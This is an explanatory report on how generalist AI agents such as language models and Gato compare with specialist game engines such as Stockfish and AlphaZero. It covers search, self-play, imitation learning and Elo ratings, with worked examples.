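# Generalist agents versus specialist game-playing and control systems

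## What makes a system a generalist or a specialist

A generalist agent is an AI system that can do many different kinds of task without being retrained for each. Large language models are the familiar example, since a single network can write code, translate and answer questions. A specialist system does one task or one narrow family of tasks. Stockfish, for example, only plays chess, and other specialists predict the shapes of proteins or fly a racing drone.

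Chess is a natural place to compare generalists and specialists because every game ends in a win, draw or loss and specialists have a long lead. IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997. In August 2025 Google opened a public arena where language models play games against each other. Google acknowledged in its announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, that Stockfish and AlphaZero, a game-playing system from its own laboratory DeepMind, would beat every leading language model "without a doubt".

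The line between generalists and specialists is harder to draw than these examples suggest. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, under narrow AI, meaning AI trained for "a specific task or family of tasks". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) also classifies it as "Superhuman Narrow AI". But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models of molecular structure as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact. The sources apply the word "general" to different things, though they agree on what AlphaFold does, and much of the argument over generalists and specialists involves the same difference in usage.

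### The parts of a game-playing system

A game tree is a branching diagram of every possible game. In chess, the root is the starting position, each branch is a legal move (White has twenty at the outset), and each tip is a finished game. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on machine learning in games, scores the tips +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. In principle, the true value of every position can then be found by working back from the tips. A position where White is to move gets the highest value among the positions one move on, and a position where Black is to move gets the lowest. A computer finishes this calculation at once for noughts and crosses, but the tree for chess is far too large, so chess programs use estimates.

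A value function estimates the expected final result from a given situation. If White is a queen ahead in chess and Black has no compensation, a good value function returns a number close to +1. A policy gives a probability for each possible action in a situation. After White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares, a policy might put 40 per cent on the Sicilian Defence, 30 per cent on the symmetrical reply, in which Black's king's pawn also advances two squares, and spread the rest over the other legal moves.

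Search means examining the consequences of possible actions, step by step, before choosing one. Suppose a policy favours capturing a pawn with the queen. A search that looks one move further finds that the opponent can then take the queen, so the program rejects the move. Plaat traces the pairing of search with an evaluation of positions to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue used the same pairing. Search suits chess because the rules determine exactly what each move leads to, and a computer can simulate millions of moves a second. A search-heavy domain is one that has an exact, fast simulator and in which a program keeps getting stronger as it examines more possibilities.

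Programmers can write a value function by hand, or a system can learn one. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. A chess program receives its reward only when the game ends, so after a forty-move loss the learning procedure must determine which moves caused the loss. In self-play, the system generates games by playing both White and Black against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of its own strength and needs no human examples.

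In imitation learning, by contrast, researchers show a network a position from a grandmaster's game and train it to reproduce the grandmaster's move. The expert can also be a machine. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, covers networks trained on human games and networks trained to reproduce the output of the chess engine Stockfish. The paper also cites evidence that a network trained on human games can earn a higher rating than any player whose games it learned from.

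A large language model begins as an imitation learner, trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. Chess games appear in that text as written moves, so after "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" the model gives a high probability to "Nc6", a common reply. This training does not enforce the rules of chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports tests in which an early chess-trained language model built on GPT-2 lost every game against the weakest version of Stockfish because it kept producing illegal moves.

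### What the word "general" can describe

A general *method* is a learning or search procedure that works on many tasks, even if each system it produces does only one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes the process that produces a chess program from the program itself, and warns against crediting the program with the abilities of the process. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with the same mind that learns everything else, but a chess program may lack the abilities of the process that produced it.

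In this report, "generalist agent" means a *trained system* that is general. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks and ran all of them with the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes a scale for this kind of generality. It runs from mastery of a single task, without transfer even to closely related ones, through a family of related tasks and then several dissimilar domains, to everything human minds do. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, is at the single-task level, a Waymo self-driving car is one level higher, and the 2022 version of ChatGPT is one above that.

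Breadth of this kind is separate from skill, as Morris and colleagues insist, and one can ask what breadth costs in skill. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) suggests a measure. For each of n tasks, subtract the generalist's accuracy from that of a specialist trained on that task alone, then average:

Generalizability cost = (1/n) × Σ (specialist's accuracy on task i − generalist's accuracy on task i)

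If three specialists score 90, 80 and 70 per cent and the generalist scores 85, 80 and 60, the generalist's average shortfall is (5 + 0 + 10)/3, or 5 points. The shortfall can be negative if practice on one task helps with another. But an average can hide a failure on a single task. A generalist that matched the specialists on 99 tasks and failed completely at chess would have an average shortfall of at most one point.

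A system can follow a wide range of instructions and still perform a narrow range of tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a single policy can serve many tasks if it takes a goal as input alongside the situation. However, the goals may all lie within one game. The network in *CHSM8* (2026) accepts requests such as "play like" a named player, but it plays only chess. Narrowing a specialist further does not always help. The network's developers also trained separate copies on the games of individual players, and most of these failed because one person's published games are far too few to learn from.

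Finally, what a system can do depends partly on its tools. A language model plays chess through a harness, the software that shows it the situation, checks its actions and gives it notes or tools. A harness that lists the legal moves will prevent many forfeits without improving the model's judgement of a position. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* compares that early ChatGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model equipped with a browser and other tools. It rates the later model higher for its effect on the world and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, but gives both models the same mark for generality. The models differ in more than their tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, but it does show that one system can have a greater effect on the world than another without being more general.

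### Hard cases

AlphaZero is a specialist produced by a general method. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. Google can therefore be right to call AlphaZero a "general game playing" model, and Morris and colleagues can be right to list it as narrow.

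The core of Stockfish's search is a general method, even though the program looks like the purest specialist. The search skips any line of play that provably cannot affect the choice of move, and the strongest shogi programs around 2016 used the same method. The 2016 version of Stockfish that Silver and colleagues described judged a position by adding up hand-chosen chess features such as pawn structure and king safety. The developers introduced a neural-network evaluation in 2020, according to an announcement cited in *ChessQA* (2025).

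A language model fine-tuned on chess, or trained further on chess data, began as a generalist but may no longer be one. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) discusses ChessLLM, a small general model that reached a rating of about 1530 after such training. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports ratings of about 2630 for a chess-trained model with the Llama architecture and about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model. Whether a chess-trained model is still a generalist depends on whether it can do other tasks, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

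A language model that calls Stockfish, a specialist chess engine, gives its user a generalist system that plays superhuman chess. The combined system is general in what it can do with tools, but its chess strength comes from Stockfish. The language model itself learns no chess by calling the engine.

### Measuring strength

Comparisons at chess rest on the Elo rating, a scale on which a difference in points predicts a score. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the standard formula. For a player who stands d points above an opponent,

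expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. With equal ratings d is 0, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), about 0.91. A lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), about 0.99. Over a hundred games, then, the weaker player can hope for some nine points in the first match and one in the second.

The 400 was chosen for convenience. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), American chess already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and Arpad Elo, who devised the system, wanted a difference of one class to mean a score of about 75 per cent. Doubling 200 gives a simple formula in which that difference means a score of 76 per cent.

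The curve flattens at the top. A lead of 1,200 points predicts a score of 0.999, which is hard to distinguish from 0.99 in a hundred-game match, so testers have to measure very large gaps through a chain of opponents of intermediate strength. The expected score also counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. A player who wins thirty games, draws seventy and loses none has scored 0.65, which the formula converts to a lead of only about 108 points.

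The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every player's rating in a federation would leave the formula's predictions unchanged, so the level of the ratings in each pool of players is a convention. *Chess rating systems*, published by the chess server Lichess, states that ratings compare players only within one pool, because servers and federations have different formulas, starting values and players. Adding a fixed number of points does not convert ratings between pools either. Under Glickman and Doan's conversion, a rating of 1500 from FIDE, the international federation, becomes about 1277 in the American system, while a FIDE rating of 2500 becomes 2570.

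Ratings of machines have the same problem, but worse. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* notes that rating lists for chess engines are based only on games between computers. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between strong humans and nearly 100,000 between engines. It was fairly accurate for both groups, but against much stronger opponents, humans did better than it predicted and engines did worse. Evenly matched engines also drew 46 to 84 per cent of their games, compared with 35 to 55 per cent for evenly matched humans. The formula therefore can't be applied to the 600-point difference between an engine rated 3,400 and a grandmaster rated 2,800.

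A neural network's chess rating can vary widely with the test conditions. *Mixture of Masters* gives a rating of 2,895, based on fast games against people on Lichess, for a network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to reproduce Stockfish's judgements. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* gives 2,682 for a model from the same team, estimated from games against versions of Stockfish. The same paper rates a small language model at 2,000 when it plays White and 1,301 over both colours; White was always the strong side in the games it was trained on.

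Reed and colleagues, introducing Gato, wrote that generic models which make better use of computing power have tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes the other side and calls universal generality a myth in practice. AlphaZero could support either view, because it is a triumph of a general method but also a system that does one thing. If specialists stay ahead where search matters, that would undercut the claim that generality always wins.

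## How AlphaZero and other game engines become so strong

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position in a single calculation, with a search, which checks that evaluation by looking ahead. The search finds better moves than the network does alone, and the network is then trained to imitate the search. DeepMind first built this loop for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017). Stockfish, the reigning champion among chess engines, was originally built around a different kind of search and has since adopted part of the same method.

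### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero's network takes in the board position and returns a policy *p* and a value *v*. In Silver and colleagues' design, the policy gives a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. The value runs from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

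Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up part of the game tree. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position once. The program then adds the position to the tree and uses its value to update the running average for every move on the path. Older Monte Carlo tree search programs estimated the value by playing the game out with fast, partly random moves, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use only the network. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in its training games.

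At every fork in the tree, a simulation takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, and P is the probability the network gave it. "Visits" counts those simulations, and "total visits" counts the simulations through all the moves in the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second term adds a bonus for moves with a high P and few visits.

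Suppose that c is 1.5 and that a position has had 100 visits, so the square root is 10.

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 70 | 7.5/71 = 0.11 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 25 | 4.5/26 = 0.17 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.2 | 5 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.90 |

The next simulation goes to C, although C has the worst average and the lowest prior probability. C has had only five visits, so its average is unreliable, and its bonus is large because the divisor is still only 6. If C's average stays at 0.40, the search will send eight simulations in a row to C before B has the higher score. If one of them finds a strong continuation, C's average (Q) rises and the search keeps visiting C.

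When the simulations run out, AlphaZero uses the visit counts to choose its move. In a match it plays the most visited move, here A. In training it picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games vary. The counts of 70, 25 and 5 become search probabilities, written π, of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The network's initial probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the search has shifted weight towards A and sharply reduced C's share. The network then learns from these corrected probabilities.

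When the self-play game ends, the rules supply the result *z*, on the same scale from −1 to +1 as the value. A little random noise in the probabilities at the top of each search makes the program try moves that the network would otherwise ignore. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs were:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

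The first term penalises the gap between the predicted result and the real one. The second, summed over all moves a, penalises the gap between the network's move probabilities and the search's. The third discourages very large weights to help prevent overfitting, with λ setting the strength of this penalty. In the example, suppose the player to move went on to win and the network had predicted 0.5. The first term is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The second is 0.87 with natural logarithms, and would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

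The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better games, and the cycle repeats. The cycle can start with an untrained network because the rules give the correct result of any finished game. A search near the end of a game reaches real wins and losses even when the network's evaluations are still random. The network learns to evaluate these late positions, and searches that begin a few moves earlier can then use those evaluations.

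This training takes a great deal of computing. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the chess network. The network had overtaken Stockfish after four hours, in tests at one second per move, and learned from 44 million games over the full nine hours. The short training time is a little misleading, because a single chip would have needed more than five years to generate those games.

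AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned by playing itself, and within 24 hours it was beating a program trained on human games. Silver and colleagues had trained that program's network, which had the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

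### From Go to chess

Go suits AlphaGo Zero's neural network unusually well because its rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry to turn each training position into eight. Chess pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so Silver and colleagues dropped this step for AlphaZero. They also made the network predict the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess has draws. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far and replaced that network only when a newer one beat it by a clear margin, whereas AlphaZero continually updated a single network.

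AlphaZero used the same network design and search settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves. In 100-game matches, it scored 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40 at Go. Plaat considers this a general form of learning from scratch, "albeit limited to three games". That limit is worth stressing because all three are two-player board games in which both players can see everything.

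### How much the search adds

Because AlphaGo Zero's network can choose moves by itself, its makers could measure what the search contributes. They entered the final network in a tournament twice, once with the search and once as a "raw" player that simply took the move with the highest probability. Programs that searched had five seconds per move. The ratings, on the paper's own Elo scale for Go, were:

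| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. That prediction is too extreme to check, but the ranking of the players shows how much search helped. The raw network was slightly weaker than a program that had needed search to beat a European champion, but with five seconds of search it was stronger than any other program in the tournament.

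This comparison still understates the role of search, because the raw network had trained on search results for 40 days and its 3,055 points include whatever it learned from them. The comparison covers only one Go network, however, and does not carry over to chess, where networks that play without search can compete with strong humans. Frequent draws also compress ratings at the top level of chess, as Silver and colleagues point out.

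In chess, AlphaZero gained more strength from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. This went against a common belief that Stockfish's type of search was inherently better suited to chess. People believed this because earlier chess programs built on Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, had been much weaker.

### The matches with Stockfish

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, with one minute per move, in a match that Silver and colleagues reported in a December 2017 preprint. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero's network needed far more computation per position, but it let the program concentrate its search on a few promising lines.

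Chess programmers soon objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta reposted on a Lichess forum as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish normally spends extra time on positions that need it, and its developers had put a lot of work into that ability. The fixed limit of one minute per move made it useless. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported the same complaint and noted that most competitions give each player a total time for the whole game. Romstad added that the Stockfish version was a year old and ran with far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested.

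Critics also objected to the amount of memory Stockfish was given. A chess engine stores positions it has already evaluated in a hash table, so that it doesn't have to evaluate them again when a different order of moves leads to the same position. According to the preprint, Stockfish had a one-gigabyte table. (ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* gives 32 megabytes, which does not match the preprint.) In the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, one participant calculated that at 70 million positions a second and ten bytes each, Stockfish would overwrite about 700 megabytes every second, making the table nearly useless in a one-minute search. Another asked whether anyone had measured the benefit of a larger table, and how much AlphaZero might gain from a library of opening moves and freedom to manage its own time. Those were reasonable questions, because both programs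 were limited to a fixed minute per move, although only Stockfish had a time-management system that the limit prevented it from using.

DeepMind ran a new match for the full paper, which appeared in *Science* in 2018. According to chess24, a chess news site, AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 played 1,000 games with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds for each move. Stockfish used its configuration from the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also won when Stockfish had an opening book.

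The remaining 839 games were draws, so AlphaZero scored 57.5 per cent, a lead of about 52 Elo points and roughly half the preprint's figure. Part of the original margin may well have come from the match conditions, although longer games between strong engines also tend to produce more draws. The critics were right about the first match, but any who expected a fair one to reverse the result were mistaken. The two engines could not be compared on equal hardware, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's neural-network chips and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

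### How Stockfish searches

Stockfish uses alpha-beta pruning to skip lines that cannot affect its choice. Suppose it is choosing a move for White and has found that one move leads to +0.1 against the best defence. It then examines a second move, and the first Black reply it checks leads to −0.4. Black can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −0.4 to White. The program can reject the second move without checking Black's other replies, and a complete search would have reached the same decision.

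Counting positions shows the size of the saving. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d moves ahead, there are b^d final positions. To prove that White can get *at least* a certain value, the program needs only one good move at each of White's turns, but it must check every reply by Black. Only half the levels then multiply the count by b, which gives b^(d/2) positions. To prove that White can get *no more* than that value, the program must check every White move but needs only one good reply to each, which gives b^(d/2) again. The two proofs together establish the exact value.

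With 30 legal moves per position and a depth of eight, the full tree has about 656 billion final positions. Each proof needs 30⁴, or 810,000, of them, so the two together need about 1.6 million. At the 70 million positions a second of the 2017 match, examining every final position would take more than two and a half hours, while examining those needed for the two proofs would take about a fortieth of a second. With the same amount of work, the search can therefore go roughly twice as deep.

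This best case occurs only if the program looks at the strongest moves first. If it always looked at the weakest first, it would cut nothing. Stockfish therefore searches to a shallow depth, uses the result to sort the moves, and searches again more deeply. It also tries promising captures early, along with moves that refuted similar lines elsewhere in the tree.

Other shortcuts skip lines that alpha-beta cannot rule out. In null-move pruning, the program lets one side pass. If that side still stands very well, the program abandons the line, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. This assumption fails in the rare positions where having to move is a disadvantage, so Stockfish uses simple tests to avoid null-move pruning there. It also looks less deeply at moves that come late in its ordering, and more deeply at checks. For endings with very few pieces, it can look up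 the perfect move in tables. AlphaZero used none of these techniques, though Silver and colleagues thought some would probably have made it stronger.

Alpha-beta search and AlphaZero's search also handle evaluation errors differently. A neural network occasionally gives a position a value that is far too high or too low. Alpha-beta selects the highest or lowest value at each level of the tree, so one such error can reach the top and decide the move. AlphaZero averages the values below each move, so the errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues give this as a reason why a large, imperfect network may work better with AlphaZero's search. They add that before 2017, alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been unable to compete with those using fast hand-written evaluations.

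### A small network in a fast engine

Stockfish's developers got around this problem in 2020 with an idea from computer shogi. In 2018, Yu Nasu had designed an evaluation network small enough to run on an ordinary processor and quick to update. A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, since a piece leaves one square and arrives on another. The program keeps the sums from the network's first layer, subtracts the contribution of the old square and adds that of the new one, instead of recalculating everything. This lets the engine use a learned evaluation and still examine enormous numbers of positions.

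Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation alongside the network until version 16.1, when its developers removed it. The change has not slowed the engine much. According to the January 2026 release notes for Stockfish 18, it reaches speeds of more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware.

AlphaZero now influences Stockfish's training data. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers used its published design to build an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero. By early 2019, Leela could beat the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero had played. The developers of Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's small, fast network learns to reproduce the larger, slower network's judgements well enough for a deep search. The developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo points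 over version 18. Some of the gain comes from chess-specific design, including new inputs that describe pairs of pawns.

Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and early 2020. Stockfish took the title back that summer, shortly before it adopted a neural network, and has won every season since. In the 2025 final it beat Leela with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. AlphaZero's general method from 2017 therefore overtook decades of hand engineering, but the engineers caught up once they added learning to their own search. Leela's volunteers have also tuned their engine for chess, so its results are weak evidence of how a plain AlphaZero would do today.

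Stockfish is currently rated about 3650 on the 40/15 list (40 moves in 15 minutes) of CCRL, a volunteer group that tests chess engines. CCRL's other lists use different scales. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, and at 3829 in another shuffled variant. An engine called Reckless leads the Fischer random list with 4101, but its lead over Stockfish is well within the margin of error. Leela, running on an inexpensive graphics card, has 4080 on that list, which is also level with Stockfish given the margins of error.

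### Learning the rules

AlphaZero learned to play well by playing against itself, but its programmers gave it the rules. During a search, it uses them to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses a learned model in place of the rules during its search.

MuZero first turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part of the network takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part gives a policy and a value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for each position. The tree search then works much as in AlphaZero, except that it moves through predicted states instead of real board positions. Training only requires a hidden state to lead to correct predictions of the policy, value and reward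 several moves later, so it doesn't have to look like a chess position.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go while planning with a learned model of the game. This brought no practical advantage at board games, because a program can apply their rules exactly, but it extended this kind of search to video games whose inner workings MuZero had no access to. MuZero still needs the real game, because it learns its model from games played under the true rules, which also determine the legal moves at each actual turn and the final result. Errors in the learned model can also mislead the search, a risk AlphaZero avoids because it searches with the exact rules.

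### What the engines depend on

AlphaZero and Stockfish first need an exact, fast simulator, which is characteristic of search-heavy domains. Chess games also have a clear result, *z*. Without a reliable *z*, AlphaZero's value network would have nothing to learn from, and the self-play cycle could not start from random play.

The third requirement is data, which the engines generate themselves. AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. Stockfish's developers also depend on games being quick and easy to run. They test each proposed change in tens of thousands of games against the existing version, and keep it only if the results are statistically convincing. By November 2026, volunteers' computers had played more than 10 billion games for this purpose. Much of the quality of even Stockfish's hand-engineered parts therefore comes from a form of trial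 and error that would be practical in few other fields.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call their approach "most directly applicable" to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. They also expect it to be useful more widely. They note that researchers first tried some learning methods on draughts and Go, and that similar methods were later used in robotics and industrial control. Those tasks lack at least some of the advantages of chess. For example, a robot's simulator is only approximate, and a real robot can't practise as fast as a program can play chess.

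## Gato and other single networks trained on many tasks

DeepMind trained Gato in 2022 to imitate recordings of other agents. It chooses its actions without search, self-play or an exact simulator. With one set of weights, it could play Atari games, control simulated robots, caption photographs, hold a clumsy conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It usually performed worse than the agents it copied. Later researchers have tried to close that gap and to find out whether training on one task makes a network better or worse at another.

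### How Gato turns every task into one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with 1.18 billion weights. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, so Reed and colleagues had to convert all their data into tokens. They split text into word fragments, as language models already do, using a vocabulary of 32,000. They cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, one per token, ordered from left to right and top to bottom. A button press became a whole number below 1,024.

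Joint angles and motor commands can take any value, so Gato has to round them. A formula squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, keeping the finest resolution near zero, and Gato assigns the result to one of 1,024 equal bins. It then adds 32,000 to the bin number so that the resulting token doesn't overlap with the tokens for word fragments. For example, a joint reading that the formula maps to 0.25 falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640.

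A recorded game or robot trial is then one long line of tokens, in which each observation comes just before the expert's action. Training reduces this loss:

L = −Σ m(l) · log p(token l | all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability Gato gave to the token that came next. If Gato gave a probability of 0.8 to the button the expert pressed, that token adds 0.22 to the loss, and if it gave 0.1, the token adds 2.30. The mask m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so image squares and joint readings add nothing. Gato therefore learns to predict the expert's actions but not what the camera will show next, so it has no model of the game that it could search the way MuZero searches its own.

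Different tasks can look identical at the start. The same simulated arm on the same table might have to open a drawer or press a button. To distinguish them, Reed and colleagues added part of a demonstration, from the same task and the same expert, to the start of a quarter of the training sequences. Half of these excerpts came from the end of an episode, where the finished job shows the goal. In tests, Gato received a successful demonstration and then continued in the same manner.

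Gato can use the demonstration to identify which of its known tasks to do, but it can't learn a new task from it. Gato can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image of 128 by 128 pixels takes up 64 of them, so sixteen images would use them all. Reed and colleagues had to train Gato further to teach it a new task.

Gato had to be small enough to control a robot arm in real time. The arm needed 20 actions a second, which left 50 milliseconds to read the cameras and produce each action. Language models more than a hundred times larger than Gato already existed, but a network much larger than Gato would have been too slow for the arm. Reed and colleagues also trained smaller versions with 79 million and 364 million weights, and found that larger networks did clearly better on the same amount of data, so Gato would probably have performed better without the speed limit.

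### How well Gato did

Of Gato's 604 training tasks, 596 involved control and eight were collections of text or images. DeepMind Lab, a single family of 3D mazes and rooms, supplied 254 of the tasks, so they were a little less varied than the total suggests. Reed and colleagues scored Gato on each control task, using a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks.

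Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44. In the other seven, the experts whose recorded play it learned from were also below human level. Gato reached human level in only about half of the 44 games where the Atari-only network did. Because Gato spent much of its training on other tasks, this result does not show whether those tasks hurt its Atari play or it simply had less practice at Atari. Reed and colleagues expected a larger network to do better.

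Although Gato was trained on many tasks, it stacked blocks with the real robot about as well as an earlier network built for that benchmark. Gato succeeded in 50.2 per cent of trials with block shapes it had not seen in training, compared with 49 per cent for the earlier network. With familiar shapes, the figures were 75.6 and 74.6 per cent. The results were mixed in BabyAI, a set of puzzles in which an agent follows written instructions. On the hardest level, Gato scored 75 per cent, while two networks trained on that level alone scored 77 and 90 per cent.

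While these comparisons measure what Gato gave up, Reed and colleagues also tested what it gained. They held four tasks out of training: balancing a pole on a cart, an assembly job for a robot arm, collecting apples in a maze and the Atari game *Boxing*. They then taught these tasks to networks that had trained on all the other data, on data from the same family of tasks, or on text and images without any control data, and to networks with no prior training.

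Pretraining on all the data gave the best result, or close to it, on the cart and assembly tasks. In *Boxing*, however, the network with no pretraining outperformed the others. Reed and colleagues suspected that the game looks too different from the rest of the data for pretraining to help.

Gato's earlier training helped greatly when the new task was close to an old one. All of its stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. Reed and colleagues then recorded 500 human-guided demonstrations of blue onto green in under three hours. After further training on these and some simulated demonstrations, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time. A network that learned the new stack from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts.

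*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review, called Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for agents that act in an environment, but said that it did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework. That assessment seems fair, because Gato showed that one network can learn hundreds of skills but gave much weaker evidence that learning one skill improves the others.

### Why imitation has a ceiling

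Most of Gato's control data came from specialists, mostly reinforcement-learning agents that researchers had trained for one task or one family of tasks. Gato minimizes its loss by giving each action the same probability the specialist gave it. If Gato did this perfectly, it would match the specialist's score, and the loss does not reward it for scoring higher.

AlphaZero's network escapes this limit because the search it imitates improves along with it. Gato's recordings stay the same however good it becomes.

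A network trained by imitation tends to perform worse than the expert it copies because small errors add up. A block-stacking trial lasts 400 steps. If the network departs from the expert on 1 per cent of steps, its chance of completing a trial without departing is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Many departures are harmless, but some lead to situations the expert never encountered, such as a block lying in a corner, where the network has no example to copy. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports this weakness in an agent that handles robot arms, navigation, games and app screens. After imitation alone, the agent was capable but rarely coped well with mistakes.

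A network trained to imitate experts can sometimes outperform them. If the experts make different mistakes at different times, a network that always takes the most probable action will avoid many of those mistakes, but not the ones the experts share. This may be how a chess network trained on human games can earn a higher rating than any player in its data.

Researchers can also raise the limit on an agent's performance by removing bad episodes from its training data. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes whose return (total reward) was at least 80 per cent of the expert's. Filtering brings the average quality of the examples closer to that of the best ones but cannot raise it beyond that, and it removes evidence about which actions lead to failure.

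### Atari networks that learned from weaker play

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network on 41 Atari games without discarding the bad episodes. The training data were recordings of single-game learners, ranging from nearly random to competent play. The network predicts both the next action and the return that will follow from the current situation, so it learns how weak and strong players behave and can distinguish the two.

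To get strong play out of this network, Lee and colleagues tilt its prediction of the return towards high values:

p(return R | expert) ∝ p(R) · exp(κR)

Returns are scaled from 0 to 1, and κ sets how strongly the formula favours high returns. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to a return of 0.2 and a probability of 0.3 to a return of 0.8. If κ is 10, tilting raises the probability of the higher return from 0.3 to more than 0.99. The network then chooses an action that a player heading for a high return would be likely to take.

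On a scale where 100 is human performance, the recordings averaged 101 and the network reached 126. Both figures leave out the best and worst quarters of the results so that a few extreme games can't dominate. A single network had therefore surpassed the average of its data without playing any games during training. Pre-training also helped it learn five held-out games quickly, but Lee and colleagues found that specialists trained on one game each were still the strongest players.

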